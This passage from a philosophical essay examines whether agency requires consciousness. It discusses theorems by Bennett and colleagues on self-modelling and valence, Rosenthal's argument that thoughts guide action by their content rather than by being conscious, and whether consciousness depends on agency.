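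| Third-order | If an agent could profit from betraying a partner, the partner won't trust it unless it can bind itself. | How often partners trusted the agent: never after a costless promise, 44% after a binding commitment over one period, and 95% over five. |

To prove the claim about the first-order self, suppose an agent's internal state is the same whether it moved the cup or someone else did. It will then act the same way in both cases, so an agent that acts differently must have different internal states. To prove the second claim, suppose a listener is equally likely to take "yes" and "no" literally or to reverse them. Without a test, the speaker succeeds half the time. But if the speaker first sends "yes" and sees the listener take it as "no", the speaker can reverse every later message and always succeed.

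These results are correct, but simple machines can meet their conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner makes the distinction that the first proof requires if it records whether its wheels or a person's foot moved it. None of the simulations measured experience, and Bennett says that the theorems do not give sufficient conditions for it. The paper relies on earlier work, including the 2024 paper, to connect the results with consciousness.

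The main theorem in that paper concerns valence. It uses a measure of how much an organism's policy narrows its ways of staying alive, so lower is better. If there are 16 ways to stay alive and the policy allows 8 of them, the measure is log₂16 − log₂8 = 4 − 3 = 1 bit. If the organism also has to sort the world into fixed categories, and these rule out 4 of the 8, the measure rises to log₂16 − log₂4 = 4 − 2 = 2 bits. So an organism that learns as well as possible can't commit in advance to categories that survival doesn't require. It has to begin with the difference between what keeps it alive and what doesn't, and build categories such as "red" from that.

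Bennett and colleagues call this difference valence. The theorem is about which possibilities remain open, and it would hold even if nobody had ever felt anything. They bring in experience next, arguing that a first-order self is part of everything an organism does and has a quality of its own, and concluding that this self is what it is like to be the organism. They also say that if felt qualities just are complex patterns of valence, then a creature with the right organisation must have them, and a zombie is impossible. That follows, but only because the premise already identifies feeling with the organisation, as *The Motivational Regress* does.

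Their other argument against zombies is that a human without felt qualities would be less efficient. But inefficient creatures are possible, and many survive when there is little competition.

Bennett and colleagues say that access consciousness requires a second-order self. On their account, information is accessible only if its owner could communicate it, which requires predicting how a listener will understand it. Block gave the ability to report much less weight, so an animal that lived alone and reasoned well, but never thought about an audience, could have access consciousness on his definition but not on theirs.

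They might object that the vacuum cleaner has nothing at stake, since on their view only vulnerable, self-organising systems are conscious. But this condition comes from their account of living things, not from the proof about telling one's own acts apart. Their account also allows some unconscious agency. They think experience begins with animals such as the housefly, and that a nematode worm learns from good and bad outcomes without experiencing anything.

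Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that felt states give human thoughts their meaning and let people control their actions as their own. Kyambadde then looks for principles that could do both in a machine, and describes a model built on them. If the model works, a machine can do both without felt states, even though humans rely on them.

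### Does a thought have to be conscious to guide action?

Even in people, consciousness may contribute less than it seems to. In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) grants that being awake is obviously useful, as are thoughts and desires, but asks whether a thought becomes more useful when it is conscious. His answer covers thoughts, desires, intentions and volitions, but not perception.

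Rosenthal argues that thoughts lead to action almost entirely because of their content. For example, a woman's desire for food and her belief that an apple is food lead her to reach for the apple because of what they are about. They would be about the same things if she didn't notice them, so they could lead to the same reasonable act. He isn't an epiphenomenalist, since he allows that consciousness may have some effects, but he thinks these are too small and varied to give it a significant function.

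Larry Jacoby's experiments can seem to count against this. People were shown a word such as "reason" and then had to complete "rea–" with any other word. They usually succeeded if they had consciously seen "reason", but tended to write it if it had flashed by too quickly. Rosenthal replies that they were trying to avoid words they had seen, and they didn't think they had seen this one. The experiment therefore shows the effect of not knowing about a word, and doesn't test whether an intention has to be conscious.

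Rosenthal's positive evidence is mixed. He cites experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people made better complex choices when they hadn't consciously deliberated. A large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no such advantage. Rosenthal also takes Libet's readiness potential to be the volition itself, which starts the movement and becomes conscious a little later. But Aaron Schurger and colleagues have argued that this build-up of brain activity may largely reflect random fluctuations, which trigger a movement when they cross a threshold. If so, the decision may come long after the build-up starts, and the feeling of deciding may not lag behind the decision. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, also finds no real threat to free will in research on conscious deciding.

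That leaves the argument about content, which doesn't depend on these experiments. One difficulty for it is that people do sums better when they work through them consciously. Rosenthal's explanation is that we learn the rules of arithmetic in words, so we apply them best in words, and putting a thought into words also makes it conscious. On his account, the improvement comes from using words, not from being conscious. He thinks conscious thoughts may have arisen in a similar way, when our ancestors began to explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires, then applied the same explanations to themselves until it became automatic.

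Rosenthal thinks a state is conscious only if the person has a further thought that she is in it, so his conclusion is mainly about one kind of self-representation. A desire that the woman doesn't notice might still be available to her reasoning, and on Block's view it might even have a felt quality. Rosenthal therefore gives good reasons to doubt that people need to be aware of their thoughts to act on them, but weaker reasons to doubt that those thoughts must be available to reasoning or felt.

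Rosenthal also disagrees with Anscombe, though partly because they use the word "intentional" differently. For Rosenthal, an act is intentional if a volition to perform it causes it, while for Anscombe the agent has to know what she is doing. Rosenthal would also reject Bayne's reason for thinking volitions must be conscious, since a desire can interact with all of a person's other beliefs and desires without her noticing it.

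### Does consciousness need agency?

Some philosophers think consciousness depends on agency instead. Edmund Husserl described falling asleep as a relaxation of the will, in which a person gradually stops striving for anything. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Matthew Soteriou have argued that being awake consists partly in actively directing one's own thoughts. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) outlines the enactive approach to the mind, on which a being's own activity helps bring forth the world it experiences, so the being doesn't just represent a ready-made world.

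One argument for the reverse thesis is that anything a person is conscious of could give her a reason to do something. A noise is a reason to close the window, and anger is a reason to calm down. If so, perhaps nothing could be conscious without being able to act, at least in thought. But even if every experience could give someone a reason to act, that doesn't prove that the experience depends on her ability to respond. A person who could only watch the sky, unable even to direct her attention, seems at least conceivable.

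Doctors rely on a connection between agency and consciousness when they examine patients with severe brain damage. They classify patients who sometimes follow commands as minimally conscious, and those who show only reflexes as unresponsive. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who had seemed unresponsive since a road accident to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. Her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Many researchers concluded that she had deliberately followed the instructions and was conscious.

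This is an inference from agency to consciousness, the direction the regress arguments require. It is reasonable because healthy people who follow such instructions are conscious and she had a human brain. It is still open to doubt, because the neurologist Lionel Naccache has pointed out that behaviour that depends on the cortex may be unconscious. The inference would be much weaker for a robot that followed the same instructions.

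The reverse thesis, that consciousness requires agency, doesn't strengthen the case that agency requires consciousness. Every conscious being might be an agent even though many agents are not conscious, just as every whale is a mammal even though many mammals are not whales. Consciousness could require agency together with something else, such as a nervous system. A being that lost all agency would then lose all experience, but a bacterium that swims towards sugar could still be an agent that feels nothing.
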